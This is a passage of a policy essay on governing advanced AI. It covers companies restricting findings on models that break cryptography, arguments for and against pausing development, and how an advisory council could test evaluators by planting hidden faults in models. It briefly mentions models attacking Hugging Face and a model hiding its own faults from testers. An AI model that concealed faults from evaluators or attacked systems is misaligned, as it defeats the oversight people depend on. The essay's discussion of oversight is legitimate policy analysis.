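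On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. They now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

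The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for caution in disclosing discoveries but not in making them. Goldwasser says cryptography is strong because people have spent decades openly trying to break it. In her view, slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, since nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

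Her argument is persuasive for cryptography, where weaknesses exist whether or not anyone looks for them and defenders can replace a weak system once they know about it. It is less persuasive for AI in general, because training a more capable model creates a new ability, and there may be no replacement ready for whatever it can break. Her argument is also slightly at odds with what the companies did. If strength comes from open scrutiny, findings that outsiders can't examine add much less strength, even when secrecy is the responsible choice for now.

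The commentator Graham Lovelace complained that none of the companies had paused to ask "Should we be doing this?" and that the government praised them instead of asking why they were trying to crack secure systems. Braun and colleagues make almost the same charge. But if the reports of the request are right, someone in government did question the work and asked the companies to stop. VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

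If a government can pull back a model, AI development is not beyond its control. Officials seem to have considered refusal in private while the public was told about upgrading its software. No ethics council took part, and outsiders cannot judge whether the NSA's reasons were good. The reported request also concerned one line of research that threatened the government's own secrets, so it is weak evidence that officials would restrain AI to protect anyone else.

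### How fast to go

Calls for limits grew in late summer 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI models' break-ins had led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs. In *Big AI to humanity*, the lawyer Matthew Butterick (2026) noted that major American newspapers had published opinion articles demanding action, including one that called for a pause.

Advocates of a pause can use both calculations above. If tests miss most dangers and nobody can recall a system after release, the only choices are to release it or refuse it, and refusal is better even if the chance of disaster is quite small. Binding limits would also address part of the race, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another as well as with China, and a single American law could restrain all three without a treaty. Restraining the rest of the world is harder, since inspectors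 would need a way to find secret training runs. A pause that nobody knows how to end would also gradually become a ban, and people would miss out on more and more treatments and tools.

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that society should deal with problems as they appear. He argued that policy based on worst cases also prevents the best cases, and that people learn more from using a technology than from imagining it. The argument works well for products that a company can withdraw. For example, a company can switch off a chatbot on its own servers within an hour if it gives dangerous advice. The argument works less well for a model published for anyone to download, because the company can't switch off other people's copies.

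People also have to react to what they learn. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it could have acted sooner to prevent its models' attack on Hugging Face, so people had a warning from experience and did not use it in time.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sets out a third position. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, and so could still transform society. With Bommasani, they now sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the things that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and organisational inertia. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology.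 Others notice the obstacles and want to preserve them.

If AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think people should then ask how to make trials faster without making them worse, instead of ignoring the trials or treating them as fixed. They accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. They think this has happened in the resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They want society to rely much more on resilience, the capacity to withstand attacks and failures.

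The cryptography dispute supports them in one respect, since replacing old encryption is a form of resilience and organisations are slow to do it. It also shows a weakness in their view, because obstacles tend to slow careful people more than reckless ones. A hospital needs approval before it uses a new tool that a thief can use without asking anyone. Faster institutions would reduce this gap, but reform takes time, and slower development would provide that time.

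They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and recommend preparing people and institutions for that. In Dean's terms this is reflexive government, because it acts on how society copes and leaves the process mostly alone. It may still be the best available policy. But governments can influence whether these models remain widely available, and a council that treats the forecast as settled will not examine what it would take to change that outcome.

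### What "not yet" would require

British research funders could postpone the balloon experiment because the scientists needed their money, but most advisory bodies have no such power. Saying "not yet" has an effect only if someone holds the technology back while the question is open. In *AI Ethics 2.0*, an editorial on AI in hospitals, the bioethicists Liao and Blumenthal-Barby call for standing bodies with "real authority to approve, condition, suspend, or withdraw" AI systems. They note that only 18 per cent of American health systems have an organisation-wide AI governance strategy. They also want repeated reviews, because a system that keeps changing may become dangerous after it has passed. A purely advisory council would need a regulator, funder or purchaser to agree in advance to wait for its report.

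The council would also have to know how much its tests miss. It could have a separate team build models with hidden faults and count how many of the faults the testers find. If they find nine out of ten, waiting for their result is probably worthwhile. If they find only one, the council should say so and choose between release and refusal. Somebody independent of the developer has to do this work, which is one reason to build the evaluation capacity that the European advisers recommended in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's November statement. Even then, a model might hide a fault of its own better than the planted ones were hidden.

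Finally, the council has to say what would change its advice and when it will look again. Suppose a hospital wants AI agents to adjust patients' medication without a doctor's approval. The council could advise against it until an independent laboratory has found no fault that could seriously harm a patient, using tests that find at least nine in ten deliberately planted faults. It could also promise to review the evidence in a year. This advice is provisional, but while it stands, the people who want to go ahead have to supply the evidence.

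Advice to wait is easiest to follow where there is no race. A hospital that waits a year to adopt a new technology may treat some patients less well than it could have, but a hospital abroad that adopts it first does not gain power over it. A national council considering whether to halt the training of the most capable AI models would also need its government to find out whether other countries had stopped.
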